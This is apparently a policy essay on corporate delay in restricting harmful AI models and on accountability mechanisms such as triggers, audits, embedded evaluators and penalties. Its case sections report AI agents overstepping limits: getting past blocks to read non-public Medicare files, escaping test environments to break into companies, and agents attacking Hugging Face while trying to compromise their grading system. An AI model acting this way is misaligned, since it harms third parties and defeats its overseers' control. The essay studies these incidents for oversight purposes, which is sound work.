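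#### Answers to Casper and colleagues

The resemblance between today's statements and the tobacco industry's is weak evidence of motive, because honest people also say they need more data, and sometimes they are right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress delayed the ban for further research, and scientists eventually found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. A list of only the cases in which delay was wrong leaves out cases like this one, so it can't show how often delay is wrong.

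One of Casper and colleagues' main targets is an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and point out that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. In a later version, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and many of the same researchers wrote that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. The two groups therefore disagree less than the criticism suggests, mostly about how much a government should do while evidence is still coming in.

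Industry objects that 15 new duties would be a burden and might lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding of these duties. They add that if the evidence later persuades legislators to go further, that is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Companies may respond to documentation rules by writing less down. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers already advise companies to be careful about recording known dangers, because opponents can use the records in court. A written threshold carries the same risk for a developer, since a plaintiff can quote it. That may be one reason companies keep their conditions vague.

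### Four delays and their dates

Dates can rule out some explanations for a delay, but they can't establish a motive. The table covers three cases in which an AI system did harm or broke into someone else's computers, and a fourth in which the disputed threshold was for telling the police about a user.

| Case | First signal | Company aware | First measure | Full measure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
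| Grok's sexualised images | May 2025, with a surge from late December | By 3 January 2026 | 9 January: image tools on X limited to paying users | 14 January: X announces a block for all users | Images were public from the start |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | None by OpenAI made public; the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | None specific to this case made public | To the agency on 10 September, to the public on 24 September |
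| Google's test intrusions | May 2026 | Late July | Changes to the tests, date not public | The same changes, finished weeks before 18 September | To the public on 18 September; date of notice to the companies not public |
| Tumbler Ridge | June 2025 | June 2025 | June 2025: account banned | No police referral before the shooting on 10 February 2026 | To police after the shooting |

#### Grok's sexualised images

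Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In May 2025 journalists reported that users were getting it to undress women in photographs. The problem grew much worse in late December, after X made it easier to edit other people's pictures. Gomez and colleagues report that Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak.

On 3 January Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, so the company knew about the misuse by then. It took another six days to limit the image tools on X to paying subscribers, and five more to announce that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still sometimes complied with similar requests.

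The need to investigate can't explain those eleven days, because anyone could see the images. A filter takes time to build, but X could have switched off image editing for everyone in the meantime. Instead, it kept the feature for paying users. That could have been to protect revenue or because payment details make offenders easier to identify, and the dates don't show which reason mattered more.

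There was no public condition for stopping the image tools that the company could claim was unmet, and it doesn't seem to have used a threshold as an excuse for delay. The case is therefore better evidence for written conditions than against them.

A badly written condition for action could still have made things worse. Gomez and colleagues note that each image on its own might score only 2 or 3 for severity, so a reviewer judging one image at a time might never have found that a threshold of 4 had been met.

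#### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got past blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the agent's first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

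OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion for roughly the first 55 of those days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on papers tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had documented it by 12 August, after finding it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company can't use a pretext to ignore something it hasn't noticed, though it is fair to ask why no monitor caught the agent at the time. The review also shows that OpenAI was looking for such cases, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant wouldn't do. However, the Hugging Face break-in was already public by then.

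The remaining 29 days are harder to explain. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, but OpenAI didn't need to finish it before telling the agency that an agent had probably broken in and that details would follow. Meanwhile, anyone else who found the same security hole could have used it.

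The government's own response shows that ordinary slowness can delay action by days, even at an agency with no sales to protect. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September in a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, provides for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked it once a day, so nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. After a weekend and some testing, the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the statistics portal offline that evening, more than five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard four days after the shutdown.

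Officials, like companies, wanted to manage publicity. The agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make anything public without mutual agreement.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track", on which the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Keeping quiet about a flaw until someone fixes it protects the victim. But OpenAI published this rule six days after the email to the agency, so it isn't evidence that the company was following a settled procedure in August.

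The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's chief executive had admitted the company's protocols weren't good enough. That admission and the choice of mailbox are both consistent with the company simply being slow. But slowness is also the less damaging explanation, so a company with something to hide would prefer it too. Internal messages sent between 12 August and 10 September would be much better evidence.

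#### Google's test intrusions

In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. The testing firm Irregular had told it to retrieve information from a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name, and had left the test connected to the internet by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and, in the other two, used credentials it found in a public repository.

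The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* says that Irregular told Google what had happened in late July, when Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic published its own cases on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and Meta followed on 5 August. Google took at least six weeks longer than either company, a delay that is hard to attribute to investigation.

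Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure, because they did no damage and the model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real systems. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google didn't regard them as misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended. Heather Adkins, the company's vice president of security engineering, said that "in this case, the model acted appropriately."

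Google applied the condition that there must be damage and found it unmet. Whether this was a pretext depends on whether Google had the rule before this incident, which outsiders can't see. The company did tell the three victims and the federal authorities, so it probably wasn't trying to hide the matter completely. Even if the rule was sincere, it was a poor one, because the same testing firm's mistakes had let several companies' models out, and other developers needed to hear about that whether or not Gemini had caused damage.

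This case and the Medicare breach show how companies behave when only they or their contractors know about a problem. Both began in tests, so they don't show how long a company would leave a harmful public product running.

#### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned a user from Tumbler Ridge in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but it did not tell the police. The user kept using ChatGPT through a second account, and on 10 February 2026, aged 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school.

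Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* summarises the province's complaint, which alleges that reviewers at OpenAI thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities. Managers allegedly refused because the case didn't meet a "higher threshold" requiring a credible and imminent threat. OpenAI has said that it saw no evidence of an imminent attack, and no court has yet decided what happened.

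If the complaint is accurate, the people who read the conversations and the people who applied the threshold disagreed. That alone doesn't show bad faith. But according to The Standard's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, the families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Thousands of referrals would have been expensive and embarrassing for the company. They would also have sent police to the homes of many people who had only written violent fiction, and might have made the serious cases harder to spot. A manager could have decided against reporting to protect the company, to avoid these harms, or for both reasons.

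OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. It explained in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that someone planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, it would refer the banned account to the police. Yet according to Infobae, the company argued in a November 2026 court filing that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school. That argument may help its legal defence, but by the reasoning in its letter, not mentioning a target is weak evidence that someone is harmless.

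Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer. If the company relaxed its criteria only after the shooting, it learned from a disaster. But if it did so in the autumn of 2025, it had months before the shooting to re-examine accounts it had already banned, and someone should ask whether it did.

The newly public conversations will show what the user wrote and how ChatGPT replied. They probably won't settle the managers' motives, which would be in the company's internal messages. The conversations also can't establish the province's claim that a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

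### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

In a well-documented aviation case, a regulator estimated the danger, took a milder measure and waited. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, to push its nose down repeatedly.

On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to recognise the problem and switch off the automatic system. Boeing started work on a software fix. Within weeks, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The public learned of this estimate only in December 2019, at a congressional hearing.

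The FAA judged that the directive would keep the risk acceptable until Boeing had finished the fix. Rough arithmetic makes that judgment less absurd than it seems, even though the figure sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground the aircraft. At one crash every two or three years, the chance of a crash in any five months is between 13 and 19 percent. But that rate was for an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were flying. Scaling the rate to the smaller fleet reduces the chance to between 1 and 2 percent.

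On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. An event with a 1 or 2 percent chance can happen, but more likely the estimate was too low. Boeing and the FAA had assumed that nearly all pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The Ethiopian crew switched off the automatic trim, as the directive instructed, but still couldn't regain control.

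China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It did so on 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two crashes had a common cause. Other regulators had treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as sufficient reason to ground it, while the FAA wanted evidence of a link first.

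Little of this proves that the FAA used its conditions as a pretext for delay. The FAA did not sell aircraft, it made an estimate it could have avoided making, and it acted within a day of getting the evidence it had asked for. Its critics blame its closeness to Boeing, to which it had delegated much of its certification work. That closeness might have influenced its judgement unintentionally.

The case is much stronger on who controls the evidence. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS before the aircraft entered service. Even a regulator acting in good faith may wait too long when the company supplying the facts has a stake in the decision.

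The directive also gave everyone a reason to keep waiting, though nobody had shown that ordinary crews could follow it in a real emergency. A developer that turns on a filter and leaves its model running could make the same mistake. The comparison does not hold for measurement, because crashes are easy to count and no AI regulator has anything like the FAA's decades of accident statistics.

### Four tests for pretext

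To judge whether a company's threshold for suspending an AI system is a pretext, outsiders can look for steps that the company would take if it intended to act on the threshold and would tend to avoid if it wanted an excuse for delay.

A company that wrote down its condition for acting before an incident can't have invented it to fit that incident. The record needs a date and should be kept where the company can't quietly edit it. A condition that first appears in a press statement, as Google's did as far as the public knows, deserves more suspicion.

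If a company raises its threshold for suspending or withdrawing a system just as the evidence approaches it, that strongly suggests a pretext for delay. Lowering the threshold after a disaster is less suspicious, although it amounts to admitting that the old one was too high. A company can also leave the threshold alone but keep asking for better proof that it has been met, which has the same effect as raising it and is harder to spot.

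Interim measures help show whether a delay is a pretext. A company that is sincerely unsure whether a danger is real will usually want some easy protection while it finds out. If it has a mild measure ready and won't use it, the delay probably has less to do with uncertainty than the company claims. A token measure is weak evidence of good faith, so the company should also be able to show that the measure works.

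*Did it actively seek evidence?* A company with a real threshold needs to know whether the evidence has reached it. It will search its logs, look for similar cases and ask outsiders to check, rather than open an inquiry with no staff and no end date. Anthropic's review of its test runs is a good example of actively seeking evidence.

| Case | Threshold fixed beforehand | Threshold moved | Interim measure | Evidence sought |
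|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | No public one for this harm | None to move | Yes, six days after Musk's warning | Outsiders counted the images |
| Medicare | No public rule for reporting until 16 September | Not known | No warning to the agency for 29 days | Yes, by a review of past runs |
| Google | Not known | Not known | Yes, changes to the tests | Its contractor reported the intrusions |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes, internally | Yes, lowered on an undisclosed date | Yes, a ban, but a second account stayed open | Staff reviewed the conversations |

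None of the four cases fails every test, and the information marked "not known" would be the best evidence of motive. The Grok case comes closest to a clear failure to act, but it involved no stated condition that could serve as a pretext. In the Medicare case, OpenAI searched well for evidence but did a poor job of passing it on. If researchers could examine many incidents at one company, they might find a pattern that no single case can show, such as investigations that run long only when the product is profitable.

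A company that knew about these tests could prepare for them by publishing a threshold so high that no evidence would ever reach it, switching on a weak filter and commissioning one study after another. If the company were asked at the start of each investigation which result would make it restrict the model, and by what date it would know, its answer would be harder to fake. A company that can't name such a result has already decided not to restrict the model.

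## Ways to hold someone accountable for not acting in time

A company's plan for restricting a model achieves little unless someone later checks whether the company followed it. Accountability for delay has four parts. A named person, the *duty-holder*, must decide by a set time. A *record* shows what that person knew and decided. A *reviewer* who doesn't answer to the duty-holder examines the record. A bad decision has a *consequence*, such as a fine or losing the authority to decide.

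A record alone achieves little. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare intrusion for 29 days before it told the Australian government, which until then couldn't question how the company had handled it. Most of the mechanisms below also supply only some of the four parts.

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 | Cause of delay it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory triggers | Law for US banks, voluntary for most AI developers | The person deciding loses money by acting |
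| Written reasons for not acting | Law for the weakest US banks, partly covered by the EU's Code of Practice for AI | Companies can invent reasons afterwards |
| A board or outsider with power to stop a model | Adopted at OpenAI for new releases | The person deciding loses money by acting |
| Independent audits | Law in Illinois, voluntary under a White House accord | The company controls the evidence |
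| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | The company controls the evidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California and the EU | Managers can silence worried staff |
| Penalties for acting late | Law for consumer products, mostly limited to late reports for AI | Waiting costs nothing |
| Contract clauses, fallback services and joint pauses | Clauses and fallbacks voluntary, joint pauses only proposed | Acting costs too much |

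### What happened when the law forced bank regulators to act

In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations (mainly mortgage lenders) stay open in the hope that they would recover. Their owners had little left to lose, so some gambled on riskier loans. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, rules that require regulators to take stronger steps as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. Regulators check several capital ratios and place the bank in the lowest tier that any of them indicates. The table uses the simplest ratio, capital as a percentage of total assets.

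| Tier | Capital | Required steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank files a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator also takes at least one stronger step, such as making the bank raise capital or replace managers |
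| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower measure of capital | The regulator puts the bank under outside control within 90 days |

A regulator can delay the last step only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, agrees. The regulator has to document why leaving the bank open would serve the insurance fund better, and the decision to wait expires unless the agencies renew it at least every 90 days.

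The law also requires a review when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount, now $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has to explain within six months why the loss occurred and how well the agency did its job.

#### The 2008 crisis

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these rules in 2011. By then, more than 300 banks had failed since the crisis began, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Nearly all the failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action still caused losses, and those losses were about as large, relative to the banks' size, as the losses from failed banks that hadn't gone through it.

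The GAO's main explanation was that capital is a *lagging indicator*. A bank can spend years making bad property loans while its capital looks healthy, because capital falls only when the bank recognises its losses. Inspectors general who reviewed failed banks repeatedly found that examiners had noticed the risky lending early but hadn't forced the bank to change, and no trigger required them to. The GAO recommended adding earlier warning signs, such as the quality of a bank's loans or heavy lending to one industry.

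Even a precise threshold can fail if the regulator helps a bank stay above it. In May 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large mortgage lender, backdate $18 million it had just received from its parent company to the end of March, which kept it in the top tier on paper. IndyMac failed that July, and the Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating.

Silicon Valley Bank was also in the top tier shortly before it collapsed in March 2023. It had lost billions of dollars on bonds, but accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The GAO later asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on things other than capital.

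Regulators and bankers told the GAO that the rules encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The rules also made it much harder to leave an insolvent bank open for years, the failure that had prompted them. They worked less well against problems that hadn't yet shown up in the number regulators were watching.

Confirmed injuries from AI, like bank capital, are relatively easy to measure but show problems late. A developer that copied the 1991 law and used injuries as triggers would repeat the law's main mistake of relying on a late indicator. Better indicators would be a rising rate of bad responses, a serious jailbreak that goes unfixed for a week, or repeated attempts by agents to get past network controls. All three are harder to measure than capital, and no accountant or regulator has standardised them yet.

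### Triggers that expire and reasons in writing

Holden Karnofsky promoted a voluntary version of such triggers in 2024 under the name *if-then commitments*. A developer promises that if its model can do a specified dangerous thing, it will have specified safeguards in place or delay its plans. Anthropic's old withdrawal rule had this form, but Anthropic replaced it in 2026, which shows the weakness of a trigger that the company can repeal.

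A law or contract could instead copy the expiring exception for banks. The schedule below is an illustration of how that might work after a credible report of a severe hazard:

- Within four hours, the person on duty applies an interim measure or signs a reason for not doing so.
- After three days, any decision to leave the model unrestricted lapses unless a more senior manager renews it.
- After ten days, the company limits the model to approved customers unless an outside reviewer agrees in writing that it can stay open.

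Under this schedule, doing nothing leads to a restriction. The time has to run from when the company receives a report, because otherwise leaving it unread would still cause delay. The company could also deny that a report was credible, so the rule could name organisations whose reports always count, such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But outsiders can have their own interests. Amazon, whose finding led to the suspension of Fable 5, also sells AI models.

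The signed reason should be short enough to write during an emergency. It should give the evidence so far, the harm expected if the model stays deployed, the result that would change the decision, the date of the next review and any objections from staff. If OpenAI had kept such a record in June 2025, a court could now see whether reviewers recommended calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge user and, if so, why managers refused. Within a day or so, the company also has to file the reason where it can't edit it, perhaps with an auditor or regulator.

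Managers might respond by signing the same vague paragraph every time. A reviewer could spot this by comparing many records, especially if the date for the next review keeps moving. Lawyers might also advise staff to leave out their doubts. Making a missing or misleading record a separate offence could discourage that.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work has met its standards. But the post also notes that Anthropic had disclosed in its stock market prospectus a delay of more than a month. Investors could sue over a false statement there, so the prospectus gives outsiders a better record than an essay does. It still wouldn't show whether the company should have acted earlier.

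### Power to overrule the chief executive

A reviewer who can stop a model takes that decision away from the people who sell it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds permitted it. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

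That arrangement avoids relying on a threshold that nobody can prove the model has reached. However, it was written for releases, and a committee that meets occasionally would probably hear of an emergency from the same managers whose delay it was supposed to prevent. The committee would need its own access to incident reports and a clear right to suspend models already in use.

Formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Directors deciding whether to shut down a flagship product would face similar pressure, although this dispute wasn't about withdrawing a model.

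A government is harder to pressure this way. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic's policy proposals would give government the authority to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks. The Fable 5 order shows why such a power would need rules about evidence and appeals.

### Independent audits

An auditor checks whether a company does what it claims to do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

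1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company deals with what they found.

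The companies later agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. None of these dates limits how long a company may take to fix a problem an auditor finds.

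The accord comes fairly close to providing a duty-holder, a record and a reviewer, but it has no penalty. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so six auditors could report on six different things. According to the text, Congress or regulators might later make the steps compulsory. Until then, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but that would be a slow way to get a dangerous model offline.

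Three state measures go further, or would have. Unlike California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

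SB 813 would have given certified companies protection from lawsuits, which might have left them with less reason to restrict a model promptly when new evidence arrived. To prevent this, the certificate would have needed to lapse if a company ignored a serious warning.

Auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they examine chooses and pays them. Amodei now wants testing and auditing written into law, and KTVU reports that he suggested that government agencies, or organisations they license, do the testing. Licensing would let an authority remove a lenient auditor. Even a strict auditor mostly discovers delay after it has happened, because an annual audit could be eleven months away when a manager decides to wait. Knowing the audit is coming may still influence the manager, if the auditor examines decisions not to act as well as the controls.

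### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company while remaining employees of another organisation. They can see problems as they arise, which limits the company's control of the evidence more directly than annual audits do.

Anthropic gave six staff from METR this kind of access in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that they received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand.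 METR can say publicly whether it thinks those cuts were justified, but it can't reveal what was removed.

The right to complain about redactions is useful because a company that deleted evidence of its own delay would risk METR announcing that the cut was unjustified. Most other evaluators have much weaker rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system at Anthropic in which evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in that tier while it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report.

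Developers didn't concede these rights easily. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters investigation in which two unnamed sources said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Trade secrets are a real concern, but to explain a model's behaviour, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it.

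Evaluators' independence is also a problem, because the companies choose them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The same article reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason for someone other than the developer to appoint and pay evaluators, though they don't show that anyone has softened a finding. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

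Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that the comparison counts against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the access as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people can find serious problems but can't rule out others.

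Bank supervision before 2008 suggests a more basic limit. Resident examiners often knew about the risky loans and couldn't or didn't make the bank stop. METR has less authority than those examiners had, since it can publish but can't order Anthropic to do anything. Excluding customer data also matters, because an evaluator who can't read users' conversations is poorly placed to notice a standing condition, such as the signs of mental distress among ChatGPT users, or to check what managers knew about a violent user. Privacy is a good reason for the exclusion, but a developer could give evaluators anonymised samples or totals.

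### Reviewing an incident afterwards

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that roughly 95 percent ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

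According to Fortune, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published reports on the attack on 26 August. OpenAI had announced its responsibility 36 days earlier. The American Conservative describes the agents as looking for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. If METR is right, moving the answers somewhere safer wouldn't be enough, because agents would still have a reason to investigate the scorer.

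The outside reviews gave a better explanation than the obvious one, and they appeared much sooner than a court case would have. METR studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but to judge whether OpenAI acted in time, a reviewer would need to know when each alert arrived, who read it, what they could have switched off and why they didn't do it earlier.

RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, although researchers said the main conclusions survived. Emphasis can matter a great deal in a report about delay, because a sentence about a missed alert has less effect on page 40 than on page 1.

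When a bank failure causes a large enough loss, an inspector general must review it, with or without the bank's invitation. The law sets what the review must cover and when it is due. A similar rule for AI could require a review whenever a developer's model breaks into another organisation's systems or a developer suspends a major model. It should also cover some near misses, because people who waited and avoided harm by luck may have made the same mistake as those whose delay led to harm. The reviewers would need a right to see logs and interview staff, which METR has asked developers to allow in private.

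### Employees who know about the delay

Staff often know about a hazard before any auditor does. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act.

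These protections make it harder for a manager to end a discussion by threatening someone's job, and monthly updates make it harder to bury a report, but neither requires anyone to restrict the model. The Californian rule also covers only some staff, and the danger they report must come from a risk that counts as catastrophic, unless they are reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. A moderator worried about one violent user would probably not be covered, even if the worry were justified.

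A law could extend whistleblower protection to any employee who reports in good faith that the company has missed one of its own deadlines. Employees could judge that more easily than whether a risk was catastrophic. Some would report trivial breaches or file reports as part of a workplace dispute, so someone would have to sort the reports. But the company could often check in minutes whether it had missed a deadline.

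### Penalties for waiting

Fines and lawsuits directly address the incentive to wait. The Peloton treadmill case is an example of a penalty for lateness. US law requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information suggesting that a product may have a seriously dangerous defect. If they aren't sure, they can normally investigate for no more than ten working days.

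Peloton began to hear in December 2018 that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects underneath it. When it reported the problem to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in March 2021, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a child. In April the commission publicly warned families to stop using the machine, and Peloton called the warning misleading. They announced a recall together on 5 May. In January 2023, Peloton agreed to pay $19 million to settle charges that it had reported the problem late and had shipped some of the machines after recalling them.

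The time limit on investigations would be useful for AI. If it had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to finish investigating by 26 August, about two weeks before it wrote to the agency. A company could still ask for more time, but it would have to explain what it was waiting to find out.

The $19 million fine was less than two days' revenue for Peloton, which took in about $4 billion in the year of the recall, and the company paid it 20 months after the recall. A manager weighing that fine against the cost of recalling a flagship product might well have chosen to wait.

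Personal liability is harder to treat as a business expense than a corporate fine. In 2023 a US jury convicted two Gree USA executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire, the first time individuals had been convicted of such a failure. Similar liability for AI would need a named person with the duty to act, or each manager could claim that the decision belonged to someone else. Personal liability could also scare competent people away from the job, so it would make sense to reserve it for deliberate concealment.

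#### Would penalties lead to concealment?

A company might respond to a large fine by hiding its delay. Suppose it has waited too long to restrict a model and would owe $50 million if it admitted this. If it stays silent and has only a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $10 million, so silence is cheaper. For admission to be cheaper, the fine for hidden delays would have to exceed $250 million, or the fine for admitted ones would have to fall below $10 million. A rule could also combine a smaller increase in the first with a smaller cut in the second, and embedded evaluators and whistleblowers would raise the chance of detection.

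Aviation has offered leniency for reported mistakes since the 1970s. Pilots and others can report in confidence to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator usually does not penalize a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days. This does not cover crimes or accidents. AI developers could get similar treatment for promptly reporting their own delays, as long as they also restricted the model. Otherwise, a company could avoid a penalty by reporting a hazard and leaving it in place.

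#### Would penalties lead to needless shutdowns?

The earlier example, in which suspension loses $2 million a day and the possible harm is $50 million, also shows when penalties become too high. If the company expects to pay a fraction *k* of the harm, it saves money by suspending once the probability of a real hazard exceeds 2/(50*k*).

| Share of the harm the company expects to pay | Probability at which it suspends |
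|---|---|
| One tenth | 40% |
| All of it | 4% |
| Five times the harm | 0.8% |

A penalty that brings *k* close to 1 corrects the company's incentive. If *k* rises to 5, customers lose the service over hazards that almost certainly aren't real. The objection therefore applies to excessive penalties, and today's fines for large developers seem far more likely to be too small than too large. But nobody can estimate the harm precisely enough to set *k* exactly, and a frightened manager may exaggerate it.

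A better rule would punish bad decision-making rather than every bad result. A duty-holder who ignored the alert would be penalized even if nobody was hurt, while one who looked for evidence, used a reasonable interim measure and recorded an honest reason would not be, even if the hazard turned out to be real. Reviewers would have to judge the decision by what was known on the day. This is difficult after a disaster, when every warning looks obvious, but easier if someone signed and dated a record beforehand.

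### Making it cheaper to act

Developers would delay less if restricting a model were less expensive and disruptive. The advice from O'Brien and colleagues on contracts and fallback services serves this purpose, and developers can follow it without a new law. A contract clause permitting suspension may not help if customers still expect compensation or leave, and a fallback may fail if nobody has tested it under full load. A regulator could ask large customers in critical sectors to practise switching to their fallback once a year.

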